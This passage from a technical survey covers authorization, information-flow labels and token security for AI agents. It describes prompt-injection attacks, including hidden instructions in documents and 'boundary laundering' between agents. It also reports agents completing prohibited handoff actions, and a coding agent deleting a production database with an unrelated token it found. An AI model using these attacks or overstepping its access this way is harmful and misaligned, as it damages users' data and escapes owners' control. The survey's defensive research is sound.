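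A separate experiment gave the attacker a legitimate place in the chain. The authorization record carried an HMAC, a code computed from the record with a secret key, so changing the record without the key would produce a mismatch. But checking an HMAC takes the same key as creating one, so every agent that could verify the record could also change it and compute a valid new code. The hospital's agent raised the maximum claim from €120 to €9,000, recomputed the code and signed its request with its own key. Every later check passed, including the insurer's.

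The HMAC worked as designed, but it proved only that someone with the shared key had produced the record, not that the patient's agent had authorized €9,000. A digital signature closes this gap because the signer keeps the signing key private and others can only verify the signature. Donno and colleagues suggest keeping the originator's signature throughout the chain, having each agent sign its own handover, or using capabilities that a holder can restrict but not expand.

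### Staying within what the user asked for

Even a fully verified chain can let through a step that nobody requested. In Gallo's example of a hostile document, the user authorizes only a summary, so a hidden instruction to delete files fails the set test. If the user's grant had also covered deleting those files, the instruction would pass. The test is only as strict as $C_0$, and standing permissions are often much broader than one request.

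*Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows* describes a checker that carries a narrower record of authority, called a *basis*, from one accepted step to the next. The basis specifies who is acting, which actions and resources remain available, for what purpose, and under what conditions. In the calendar example, the user allows the assistant to read one calendar to find free times, but not to contact anyone.

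When the model proposes reading the calendar, the program that controls its tool calls builds its own description of the call from the logged-in session, the tool's registered definition and the actual arguments. It does not accept the model's explanation as evidence. The call fits the grant, so the program runs it, stores a fingerprint of the output and saves a basis for the next step. The new basis cannot be broader than the old one.

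The model next proposes searching related emails. The program uses the stored fingerprint to trace the proposal back to the calendar step, loads the basis saved there and finds no permission to search email, so it blocks the call before the mail service receives it. It would block the call even if the calendar output had mentioned a particular email thread, because the grant still wouldn't cover that thread. The program adds nothing from a blocked step to the accepted history, so no later step can use it as justification.

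The researchers first tested the checker on 1,248 workflows, of which it should have blocked 1,008. It blocked all of these. The best simpler method, which combined a list of allowed tools with a history of permitted resources, missed 509. The correct answers came from the same rules the checker implements, so this result mainly confirms that the program follows its specification.

A harder test used 300 workflows generated by a language model that had no access to the checker or its rules. The checker blocked 207 of the 223 violations it encountered (92.8%) and no permitted steps. The best simpler method blocked 68.8% of violations. Most of the checker's misses involved plans that referred to earlier notes without enough evidence of where the notes came from. The researchers counted only decisions they could judge from explicit facts about the tool calls, which excluded cases that depended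 on ambiguous language.

The checker must start from a suitably narrow grant. Zhu and Wang produce one with an *intent certificate*, a short-lived record of the actions, resources and limits that a user's message supports. A program derives the certificate from the message, possibly with a model's help. The certificate can remove permissions from those in the agent's credential but cannot add any. The system hides tools that the certificate doesn't cover, then checks the contents of each proposed call.

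One of their examples is the request "find duplicate records, show them to me, and delete the one I approve". A single certificate for the whole request would let the agent delete records while it was still reading them, before the user had chosen one. Zhu and Wang split the request into two grants:

- A certificate for reading and summarizing lets the agent find the duplicates and present them.
- A certificate for deletion comes into existence only after the user has selected a record and confirmed the choice. It covers that record alone.

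If the agent then tries to delete a different record, the certificate doesn't cover the call. The user anticipated a deletion in the original sentence but couldn't authorize a specific one because they had not yet seen the candidates.

In 306 trials on synthetic tasks, the full system carried out no unsafe actions. It accepted some drafts of actions that went beyond the request, at rates between 9% and 27%, but none of these drafts ran. Stricter processing removed them but made the system much less useful. Zhu and Wang conclude that the main difficulty is writing a certificate that matches the request precisely. An overly broad certificate can't exceed the credential's permissions, but it may let the agent do something the user never asked for.

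### Inheriting someone else's plan

Agents may carry out a harmful plan that reaches them as unfinished work, even when they would refuse the same request made directly. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, using 20 scenarios in areas such as software releases, refunds and medical communication. In each scenario, the agent could use inspection tools that revealed why the harmful action was prohibited.

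The researchers tested each model on every scenario in three forms: a legitimate task, a direct request for the prohibited action, and the history of another agent that had already accepted that request. They generated the histories with a modified model that rarely refused. Each history ended with the harmful tool call ready but not run, and the tested model took over as the successor, receiving only the message "Continue". The researchers counted harm only if the successor itself completed the prohibited action.

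| Model | Legitimate task | Direct request | Handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| deepseek-v4-flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| glm-5.3-flash-ioa | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| glm-5.3-ioa | 0% | 20% | 55% |
| deepseek-v4-flash-ioa (call shown as text) | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 through a third party (call shown as text) | 0% | 21% | 53% |

For the last two, the researchers wrote out the pending call as text because some providers reject a history that ends with an unfinished call.

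The sample is small, with one run per scenario in each form, and all the histories came from one model. The increase for Qwen is too small to mean much, since only three scenarios changed, one of them from harmful to harmless. For deepseek-v4-flash, nine scenarios changed, all from harmless to harmful.

A pending tool call seems to affect whether harm follows more than the length of the history does. When the researchers cut the histories short for glm-5.3-flash-ioa, harm followed in 6 of the 22 runs where the shortened history ended with a complete tool call, and in none of the 38 where it ended partway through text. This supports Agent libOS's practice of discarding pending actions when it restores a checkpoint.

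Wu and colleagues conclude that an agent does not gain authority by inheriting a previous agent's history. They recommend that, when work resumes, the successor obtain new authorization tied to the current principal, policy, target and scope. They did not test this defence. A gate that applied it would start from the root grant and ignore how far the previous agent had got.

### When the origin is unknown

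Sometimes the gate can't establish whether a step has a valid origin. For example, the records may show that the testing agent received its task from the coding agent, but not where the coding agent's task came from. Someone may have forged the request, or a server may have lost a record. Under Liu and colleagues' draft, a verifier that can't find a trusted key for an agent must treat that agent's signature as unverifiable, which is different from finding the signature invalid.

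Tracing can also fail when a step depends on more than one earlier step. A report that combines two authorized documents, for example, depends on both of the steps that fetched them. The MCP consistency checker accepts only one predecessor for each step, so it blocks the report even when both sources are legitimate. Gallo's model and Liu and colleagues' draft also cover only chains without branches that rejoin. Yet agents' work often branches and rejoins, as when a coordinator collects results from several subagents.

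An ambiguous instruction leaves it unclear whether a step was authorized, even when the gate has identified who gave the instruction. For example, a maintainer's request to "clean up the old branches" may or may not cover a branch that a colleague used last month. When Zhu and Wang's system has low confidence in its reading of a request, it asks for clarification instead of falling back on the credential's broader permissions. If a request seems to call for incompatible kinds of action, the system refuses it or splits it. The confidence score comes from a classifier that can be wrong, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the system understood what the user meant.

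Principals may also disagree. Suppose two maintainers have equal rights over a release, and one tells the agent to publish today while the other tells it to wait. Gallo's rule follows one chain at a time, so the first maintainer's request would pass regardless of the second's. If the company lets either maintainer stop a release, the second message could count as a revocation. If it has no rule for such conflicts, tracing the chains more carefully won't resolve them, because both lead back to someone entitled to decide.

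## Taint acceptability: whether the data behind a step allows it

The data behind a step can make it unsafe even when the step traces back to someone entitled to ask for it. The maintainer asked for the bug fix and its release, but the fix may contain code from a stranger's attachment, or a customer's password that the agent copied from a log. The gate checks taint acceptability by comparing labels on the data behind a step with the rules for that step. Computer scientists call the general method *information-flow control*.

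### Integrity and confidentiality labels

An *integrity label* records whether the system trusts the source of some data, which determines what the data may influence. A *confidentiality label* records who may read the data, which determines where it may go. A bug report on a public website is untrusted but not secret, while a company's payroll is both trusted and secret.

When an agent derives new data from several inputs, the result inherits the most restrictive label of each kind. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, write this *join rule* as

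$$\ell_z = \ell_x \sqcup \ell_y$$

for data $z$ derived from $x$ and $y$. If $T$ means trusted and $U$ untrusted, then $T \sqcup U = U$, so one untrusted input makes the whole result untrusted. A confidentiality label can list the permitted readers, and the join then keeps only the readers that all the inputs share. If Ann, Ben and Cal may read one document and Ben, Cal and Dee may read another, only Ben and Cal may read a summary of both.

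*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies the rule to everything in the model's context, because its software cannot trace exactly which inputs shaped an output. A fix that the agent writes after reading the bug report is therefore untrusted, even if the report contributed only a line number. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that persist across requests, orders trust in the opposite direction and describes the same operation as raising confidentiality and lowering integrity.

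### The condition a sink tests

Before a tool call runs, a program outside the model compares the call's labels with the tool's policy. In Kolluri and colleagues' notation, $\ell$ is the label on the decision to call tool $f$, and $\ell_i$ is the label on its $i$-th argument. The call may run only if

$$\ell \sqsubseteq \pi_f \quad \text{and} \quad \ell_i \sqsubseteq \pi_i \text{ for every } i,$$

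where $\pi_f$ and $\pi_i$ are the most restrictive labels the policy accepts, and $\sqsubseteq$ means "no more restrictive than".

Costa and colleagues consider two policies enough for most tools. Under *trusted action*, the decision to call the tool must be trusted, and so must any arguments specified in the policy. Under *permitted flow*, every recipient of the data must be among its permitted readers. For a tool that sends data out, they accept a call that satisfies either policy. An agent acting on a trusted decision can therefore send a document to someone outside its reader list, on the assumption that the user intended it. They note that requiring both policies gives a stronger guarantee.

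If a system labels the decision to act separately from the action's arguments, it can allow a safe action even when the arguments contain untrusted data. In an example from Costa and colleagues, an agent may send a message whose text comes from a web search, provided that trusted data determined the recipient and the decision to send it.

For the bug fix, the labels might be:

| Data | Integrity | Permitted readers |
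|---|---|---|
| Maintainer's request | Trusted | Company staff |
| Outsider's bug report and attachment | Untrusted | Everyone |
| Existing source code | Trusted | Company staff |
| Fix written from all three | Untrusted | Company staff |

The same fix passes at some sinks and fails at others:

| Next action | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Save a draft on a separate branch | None | Allowed |
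| Run the fix on an isolated test server | Company staff may read it | Allowed |
| Publish it to production | Trusted code | Refused |
| Post the patch in reply to the outsider | Everyone may read it | Refused |

The fix has the same label in all four rows, but the answer differs because a bad release reaches every customer and is harder to undo than a bad draft. A gate therefore has to check the data again before each phase, even if the data was acceptable for the previous one.

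Passing the tests doesn't change the label either, because hostile code can pass them and still do something they don't check for. Before the release can go ahead, someone authorized to do so has to review the fix and mark that exact version as trusted, which is called *endorsement*. The counterpart for secrets is *declassification*, which widens the set of people who may read some data.

### Keeping untrusted data out of the plan

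CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, separates the plan from the data it handles. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A *privileged* model reads the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short program. A *quarantined* model, which has no tools, extracts values such as a client's name from untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks a policy before every tool call. A hostile sentence in an email can change a value but can't add a step to the plan.

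In the bug-fix example, the privileged model would plan to read the report, have the quarantined model draft a fix, test the fix and request publication. The stranger's demand to switch off the limit on login attempts could not become a new step. It could still influence the code the quarantined model writes, so the production server would have to check the label on that code.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on systems where one agent delegates work to others. They divided the tools in AgentDojo, the benchmark of hidden instructions, among specialist agents and ran 949 attacks on each model in each configuration. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

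| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the benchmark without help, but the researchers warn that these attacks are fixed and that attackers who adapt have succeeded against every frontier model tested.

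All the attacks that got past CaMeL in each agent exploited what Peters-Gill and colleagues call *boundary laundering*. In their demonstration, a user asks the system to summarize job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The database contains a hidden instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent handles the database output as untrusted data, but that label is lost when it places the summary in its message to a notification agent. The notification agent treats the message as its user's instruction, so its plan now includes the email.

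Multi-CaMeL splits each message between agents into two channels, one for instructions and one for data. The interpreter blocks anything derived from a tool's output from entering the instruction channel, and labels travel with the data. The researchers enabled no data policies in their tests, so the results measure only the protection from separating plan and data, not from checking labels at the sink.

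The separation makes agents less capable. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, using CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average and 0.85 points for those two. One reason is that the privileged model has to write its program before seeing any data. Untrusted data can determine which of the program's branches runs, but the agent can't invent a new approach after an unexpected result.

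Nikolaou and colleagues use the fixed plan to find label problems early. Their extension converts the program into a map of every path it could take, labels the variables and checks the map against rules such as never sending money when the recipient or the amount is tainted. If a path breaks a rule, the privileged model receives that path and tries to repair the plan. A gate like this could catch a plan that leads to publishing untrusted code before the run starts, instead of hours into it. It may also reject some safe plans, because it assumes a loop could run any number of times. Labels that depend on what a tool returns still need a check during the run.

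### Tracking labels while the agent plans

FIDES, a system by Costa and colleagues, lets the model plan step by step and keeps a label for the model's context. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the context's, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading the data. If the model reads the data, the context takes on the data's label, and later actions that need a trusted context fail.

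In FIDES, a quarantined model can also answer a question about the hidden data in a fixed format, such as yes or no, and the label records that format. A policy may then accept a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted email, because the email's author can influence only one bit. Whether that is safe depends on the question. If the answer decides whether to skip a security review, an attacker who controls that bit could get the review skipped.

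In the 2025 tests, no attack that broke the policies succeeded against FIDES with its checks on. But Costa and colleagues labeled a data field untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, and a company using FIDES doesn't know in advance which fields an attacker will choose.

Prudentia, a successor system from Kolluri and colleagues, shows the model which labels and policies apply so that it can plan around them. The researchers measured the share of AgentDojo tasks each agent finished without a person's approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that needed approval for every consequential action finished 24.3%. Basic label tracking raised this to 35.5%, FIDES to 50.1% and Prudentia to 59.1%.

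Prudentia can also ask a person to endorse data instead of approving actions one at a time. For an email that lists ten tasks, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. But the endorsement also covers any other instruction hidden in the email. The researchers assumed in their tests that people would approve the right things, and they left the design of the approval screen to later work.

Another test used simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, with hostile instructions in issues and posts. Prudentia treated text from users as untrusted and the sites' own buttons as trusted. Attacks diverted an unprotected agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and site, but never diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals. The legitimate tasks were posting a comment and upvoting a post, which an agent can do without reading what users wrote, whereas fixing a bug from its description is harder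 to do without reading that text.

### One label for the whole session

A simpler design keeps a single label for the session and raises it whenever the agent accesses something more sensitive. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) describes such a design, developed at Microsoft. It addresses tools that are unsafe only in combination. For example, an agent with a file reader and a web client can send an internal document to an outside server.

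Each tool has a policy that includes a sensitivity level: Public, Internal, Confidential or Restricted. Before a session starts, the system combines the policies of all the tools it will use and keeps the strictest value of each setting. Adding a tool can therefore only tighten the result. The system has two modes:

- In *clearance mode*, the default, every tool must have clearance for the most sensitive level in the set. A tool with Internal clearance can't join a session that includes a Confidential one.
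- In *taint mode*, the less sensitive tool may join, but its output keeps the higher label.

Both modes refuse to combine anything above Public with a tool that sends data outside the organization.

The researchers applied the rules to every pair and triple in a catalogue of 32 tools governed by 16 policies.

| Combination | Number | Blocked in clearance mode | Blocked in taint mode |
|---|---|---|---|
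| Pairs of policies | 120 | 79.2% | 42.5% |
| Triples of policies | 560 | 95.5% | 60.5% |
| Ordered pairs of tools | 992 | 71.0% | 32.5% |
| Triples of tools | 4,960 | 90.7% | 47.4% |

These are shares of possible combinations, and the combinations a company's real tasks need may be mostly permitted or mostly blocked. The shares also depend on how the catalogue assigns levels. Clearance mode blocked 95 policy pairs, 91 of them because their levels were mismatched. The email policy conflicted with every other policy, so no agent using this catalogue could read a file and then email someone about it.

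A tool cleared for Confidential data may open only public files in a given session, so the system also tracks what the agent actually reads. Schneider and colleagues illustrate this with three sessions:

1. A research agent reads public documents, queries a product catalogue, runs a script and posts a summary to Slack. The session stays at Public and finishes normally.
2. A data-analysis agent begins in the same way, then queries employees' salaries, which are Confidential and must stay inside the company. The query succeeds and raises the session's label. When the agent later tries to upload a file to the cloud, the system blocks the upload and ends the session.
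3. An agent reads a restricted legal memo in its first step. Its next call goes to an outside service, so the system ends the session immediately.

The catalogue's rules would have prevented the first two sessions from starting. It classes the tools for running scripts and querying databases as Confidential, and both modes forbid combining these tools with Slack or a cloud upload. The examples therefore show the runtime check working alone. The two checks together would also have stopped the harmless session.

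This design has no integrity label to track whether data can be trusted. The stranger's bug report is Public, so the session stays Public after the agent reads it, and the session label would not stop the agent from releasing code copied from the attachment. A gate for the bug-fix agent would need an integrity label as well.

### Removing capabilities before the data arrives

Raising a label only helps if every component that could leak the data learns of the change in time. An agent may have several calls running at once, and one of them could send data out before the new label takes effect. Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, a design published by the internet company Cloudflare, addresses this with a mechanism called the *Trust Ratchet*. It removes capabilities first and releases the data afterwards:

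1. A tool returns data that the policy marks as protected. The harness, the program that runs the agent's tool calls, keeps the data out of the model's context.
2. The harness and the network controls stop using the old permissions, cancel or finish outstanding work and close or re-authorize open connections.
3. Each enforcement point confirms that it has adopted the new restrictions.
4. The harness releases the data once all the confirmations have arrived. If one is missing, the data stays where it is.

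Silverlock's worked example is an agent that reconciles a finance team's accounts each night. Its task allows it to fetch a report from a payment processor, read two ledgers, open a support case with the processor and post a summary to the finance channel. The processor's report counts as protected, so the ratchet removes access to the processor and its support desk before the agent sees the report. One ledger contains a planted note telling the agent to attach the full account history to a support case. When the agent tries to do so, the harness blocks the attempt, although the original task permitted support cases. The agent can still post its summary, which can contain a status and some totals but no free text.

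Lost capabilities return only in a newly authorized task that runs in fresh isolation. Even a person with authority over the current task can't restore them there. This rule is stricter than Zhang and Zhang's monitor, which can restore authority within the ceiling when the evidence supports it. Protected data can enter the new task only with a label at least as restrictive as before, unless an authorized declassification has lowered the label.

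The ratchet's main purpose is to prevent leaks, but an operator chooses which events trigger it. If reading an outsider's text triggered it, the bug-fix agent would lose permission to publish as soon as it opened the report. A second task would publish the fix after a reviewer endorsed it.

Silverlock presents an architecture but reports no measurements. The ratchet also can't stop data from leaking to an approved destination that an attacker controls, or through a permitted output format loose enough to carry it.

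### Labels that spread until nothing is allowed

Under the join rule, labels only become more restrictive. After enough steps, everything the agent handles may be both untrusted and secret, in which case every useful action fails. This problem is called *label creep*. It is worse for an agent that serves a whole team, because only people allowed to see everything in the agent's context may read it.

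One reply is isolation, which means dividing the work among agents so that a label on one context doesn't reach the others. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated how far this helps. They generated thousands of artificial tasks, marked some tool calls as sensitive and measured the share of calls that either introduced the sensitive label or ran under it. Three choices reduced that share:

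- **Direct links between agents:** a message passed through an intermediary taints the intermediary too. Across nine network layouts, the density of links had a correlation of −0.96 with the loss.
- **More agents:** each has its own context, although the number of links to monitor can grow with the square of the number of agents.
- **Grouping sensitive tools:** giving them to a few agents keeps the others clean.

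None of these choices prevented label creep. Even in an ideal layout, where agents communicated directly and only when the task required it, an agent that needed a sensitive result inherited that result's label. The simulation used no language models and counted every sensitive call as a loss, including calls that a real policy might allow. It therefore measures how far labels spread, and real tasks could fail less often.

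Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a way to relax labels. It is hard to decide who or what may do so, because an attacker who influences an agent could get the agent to declare its own data clean. In *SafeFlow* (2026), a label stays until the action meets an explicit release rule, and the model's explanations can serve as evidence but can't clear the label. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests that a valid signature could justify a narrower label, for example on code changes from an authenticated maintainer.

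Kolluri and colleagues let people endorse untrusted data but deliberately left out a general option to declassify secrets. They ask for approval of each disclosure instead, because whether someone should share private information depends on the recipient and the occasion. The same reasoning applies to high-stakes endorsements. A reviewer can endorse the fix for release without making the whole bug report a trusted source of instructions.

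### Influence that leaves no matching text

Models paraphrase, so labelling an output only if it contains text from a labelled source is an unreliable way to limit label creep. In an example from *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a web page tells a research agent to reword a confidential patient note in an analyst's style and include it in its report. The report reveals the diagnosis and treatment without repeating a sentence of the note.

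Text can also influence an action without appearing in it. In another of their examples, a poisoned search result contains a claim that company rules require sending all findings to a certain web address before running any code. The agent sends its findings there. Nothing in the findings came from the poisoned result, which changed only the agent's choice of tool.

Cai and colleagues built NeuroTaint, a tool that looks for both kinds of influence in an agent's records. It searches for copied text, then for similar meaning. If it finds neither, it uses a model to judge whether the agent would have made the same call with the suspicious source replaced by neutral text. They tested it on 400 scenarios, half of which contained a real flow from source to sink. NeuroTaint missed 13 of the 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms. FIDES, tested as a detector on the same scenarios, missed 92 and raised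 106 false alarms.

The comparison understates what label tracking can do, because the FIDES baseline mainly looked for known paths from one tool to another. Under Costa and colleagues' join rule, the poisoned search result would make the whole context untrusted as soon as the model read it, and a trusted-action policy would block the call that followed. The rule catches hidden influence because it assumes that anything the model reads can affect every later call, so it also blocks many harmless calls.

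NeuroTaint can't replace that rule in a gate because it examines runs after they finish. Its findings could still help designers see which labels are broader than necessary. FIDES restricts where secret content goes, but someone who can see the sequence of tools the agent calls may infer part of the secret. Costa and colleagues accept this risk because preventing it would rule out almost any outside call after the agent had read a secret.

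### Memory that outlives the session

Labels need to last as long as the data they describe. In Cai and colleagues' third example, an agent saves a confidential revenue forecast to its long-term memory. Three days later, in a new session, it retrieves the note and copies the figures into a report. A system that tracks labels only within a session would treat the note as ordinary content from the agent's own memory. According to *MemLineage* (2026), FIDES has this gap because it erases its labels at the end of each run.

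The remedy is to store the label with the data and restore it on retrieval, as NeuroTaint does. An attacker who can edit the memory could then change the stored label from "untrusted" to "trusted". MemLineage digitally signs the label together with the memory entry, so changing the label invalidates the signature. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) requires labels on everything written to memory and treats the agent's replies to users as sinks with labels of their own. That prevents a note from one team's private discussion from resurfacing in a public chat.

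Checkpoints need to keep the labels too. If the bug-fix agent restores its noon checkpoint without them, the code from the stranger's attachment will appear to be the company's own.

### Input without a label

Much of what an agent reads has no label, and published designs handle it differently. Schneider and colleagues' system treats a session's input as Public if nobody has classified it. Under Silverlock's design, a task with unclassified input either starts with restricted capabilities or doesn't start.

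Silverlock's rule is the safer default for a gate and follows the principle of fail-safe defaults. Wrongly restricting a harmless file only causes a delay, whereas a system that assumes an unlabelled file is public may post it to Slack before anyone discovers that it contains salaries.

The cautious approach is to treat data without an integrity label as untrusted and data without a confidentiality label as secret. The agent can usually still read such data and draft from it, but actions such as publishing or sending wait until a trusted person or system has assigned a label. When only the content can show how sensitive a response is, Silverlock's harness holds the whole response until it has classified the content and removed any capabilities the policy requires it to remove.

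## Credential validity: what a working token proves and what it does not

After a reviewer endorses the fix, the agent still needs a credential that the deployment server will accept. This is usually an access token, a piece of data that an authorization server issues and a service accepts as evidence of permission. A genuine token may have been issued for work unrelated to the release the agent is about to make.

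### Six tests for a token

| Test | What the gate checks | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer and signature | A trusted server issued the token and nobody has altered it | The token is forged, damaged or from an issuer this service doesn't trust |
| Validity period | The token has started and has not expired | The agent needs a new token, though the task may still have permission |
| Audience | The token names this service | The token is for another service, and someone may be replaying it here |
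| Scope | The token covers this action on this resource | The agent is attempting more than the token allows |
| Key binding | The sender holds the private key tied to the token | Someone may have stolen the token, or the agent has changed keys |
| Agent and task | The token belongs to this agent and this job | The agent is using a credential meant for other work |

The last test usually needs information from outside the token, such as a record of the task for which the system issued it.

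The right response depends on which test failed. *AIP* (2026), a protocol for proving agents' identity to tools and other agents, gives the two main kinds of failure different error codes. Expired tokens, bad signatures and revoked keys count as authentication failures, while insufficient scope or an exhausted budget counts as an authorization failure. A new token can fix an expiry, but an agent that seeks a more powerful token because its scope is too narrow is evading the check.

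The gate must also detect refusals. Railway, a cloud hosting company, says in its *Public API* documentation that when a request fails authorization, the API returns status code 200, which normally signals success, and reports the refusal in a list of errors. A gate that checked only the status code would record the refused action as done.

### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe*, which draws on a post by PocketOS founder Jer Crane, reports that the agent was doing routine work in a test environment when it encountered a mismatched credential. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume hosted by Railway.

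The agent then searched for a token and found one in an unrelated file, according to Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*. Crane had created that token to add and remove custom domains. The agent used it to delete the production volume and its backups in a single nine-second call.

The token passed every test that Railway's server applied. Railway had issued it, it still worked, and it was for the right service. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the token gave access to everything in the account, so its scope was sufficient. It was a *bearer token*, which works for anyone who has a copy, so there was no key to check. The token would have failed a test of agent and task, since it was for managing domains and the agent was doing something else. The deletion also lacked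 origin authorization, because nobody had asked for it. But the agent called Railway's programming interface (API) directly, so a gate around its usual tools would not have intercepted the request.

Crane said that nothing had warned him how much the token could access. Abdelwahab agrees that the creation screen didn't make this obvious, but points out that Railway already offered narrower tokens. A project token for the test environment could not have accessed production. But if the domains were in production, a production token might still have allowed the deletion.

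Railway recovered the data and changed how deletion works. Volumes deleted through the API can now be recovered for 48 hours, as volumes deleted from the dashboard already could. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) cites the incident as the reason. Abdelwahab adds that Railway now also delays deleting backups and will reconsider how it presents the choice of token. The company's documentation still offers an account token that can do anything its user can. The changes therefore make this kind of mistake reversible but don't limit what such a token can do, and a recovery period doesn't help if an agent leaks data.

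### What narrower scope prevents

Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, measured how much difference scope makes once an agent has gone wrong. Five small open models worked on tasks involving files, calendars, mail and payments, and read content containing planted hostile instructions. Hagverdiyev recorded the action each model chose next, then submitted the same request under four kinds of authorization, resetting the environment each time.

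| Authorization | Harmful actions carried out |
|---|---|
| Broad token, with no limit on actions or resources | 1,649 |
| Token limited to the task's actions and resources | 0 |
| Limited token with proof that the sender holds its key | 0 |
| Limited token with a separate policy program | 0 |

The models chose an action outside the task 2,054 times, and some of those requests failed even with the broad token. The limited tokens didn't block any permitted request. The broad token named the task, but the service had no list of what that task allowed, so naming it didn't block any requests.

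Proof of the key added no measurable benefit here because scope had already stopped every harmful action. It also protects against a thief using a copied token, whereas these agents were using their own. The main limitation is that Hagverdiyev wrote the permissions for each task by hand. The results show that a correct scope works, but writing one for an open-ended task is harder.

### Exchanging a broad token for a narrow one

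*RFC 8693*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, sets out a token exchange standard that lets an agent trade one token for another suited to the next step of its task. The request includes a *subject token*, which identifies the person or program on whose behalf the agent is acting. It can also specify the service the agent wants to use and the scope it needs, and include an *actor token* that identifies the agent. The authorization server checks the tokens and applies its policy to decide what to issue. In one of the standard's examples, the new token works at a single backend service for one minute.

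For the bug fix, the agent could wait until the tests pass and then request a token for one release on the deployment server. The token should identify both the agent and the maintainer, which is known as *delegation* in the standard. With *impersonation*, the token identifies only the maintainer, so the deployment server can't distinguish the agent's request from the maintainer's.

Combining several needs in one request can produce a token that is too broad. If the agent asks for permission to read and publish, and names both the test server and the production server, it is asking for both permissions on both servers. To allow reading in production but publishing only on the test server, a gate has to request two tokens.

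The exchange also leaves no lasting link between the old token and the new one. Jones and colleagues note that extending the old token does not extend the new one, and the standard does not guarantee that revoking the old token will invalidate the new one.

### Proving possession of a key

A stolen bearer token works for the thief. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), defined by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, in *RFC 9449*, makes a copied token useless without a matching private key:

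1. The agent's software creates a pair of keys, and the authorization server ties the token to the public one.
2. For each request, the software signs a short proof with the private key. The proof contains the request's method (such as `GET` or `POST`), its web address, the time, a unique identifier and a fingerprint of the token.
3. The service checks the signature against the key tied to the token, compares the proof with the request and rejects a proof that is too old. It can also remember identifiers so that nobody uses the same proof twice.

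Fett and colleagues state that a valid proof is not enough for an access decision. The proof doesn't cover the query part of the address or the body of the request, which often contains a tool call's arguments. When the bug-fix agent sends a `POST` request to the deployment server, the same proof would be valid for a different package or target.

The gap is wider when many operations share an address. Railway's API has only one address, so a request for the user's name and a request to delete a database can have the same method and address. DPoP's designers left the request body out of the proof to keep DPoP simple, and they rely on the encrypted connection to protect the body in transit. Encryption stops an outsider from changing the request, but the agent can still put the wrong package in the body.

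A gate can close part of the gap by adding a hash of the body to the proof, which the standard allows. *Auditable Session Admission for Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2026) does this for organizations that train a model together. It first puts the data into a standard format so that differences in spacing or field order don't change the hash. In *Agent Control Protocol* (2026), the service issues a random, single-use challenge that expires after 30 seconds, and the agent signs it together with the method, path and body hash.

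The agent's signature over the request body proves only what the agent sent. The gate must also compare the body's hash with the one recorded when someone approved the action. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a design from the identity company ChainIT, does this for payments. It hashes the payer, payee, amount and other details, and issues a single-use credential for that exact hash. The component that submits the payment recalculates the hash from the instruction just before sending it. A release could work the same way, with a hash of the package and its destination.

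Proof of possession also doesn't show whether an attacker is influencing the agent. Fett and colleagues warn that hostile code inside the client can keep producing valid proofs while the client is online, even if it can't copy the key. It could also prepare proofs with future timestamps for use elsewhere, unless the service requires each proof to include an unpredictable value that the service recently supplied. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) proposes keeping the keys in a separate wallet program, outside the model's context, so that the model can't leak them. But a misled model can still send the wallet signing requests, so the wallet needs its own rules for what to sign.

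### When the token and the task end at different times

A token that outlives its task gives access that nobody needs any more. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) gives the example of a token stolen from a travel-booking agent on public Wi-Fi. Days after the booking session, the thief could use it to change the flights or add payments. The analysis found that the Agent2Agent protocol did not enforce expiry on such tokens. Ding and colleagues found almost no research on retiring a token when the authority behind it lapses.

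One remedy is to remove the credential when its task ends. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) proposes creating an agent for one task, basing its permissions on the task's description, and removing both the agent and its permissions when the task finishes or times out. This would leave no standing token on the machine for a later agent to find.

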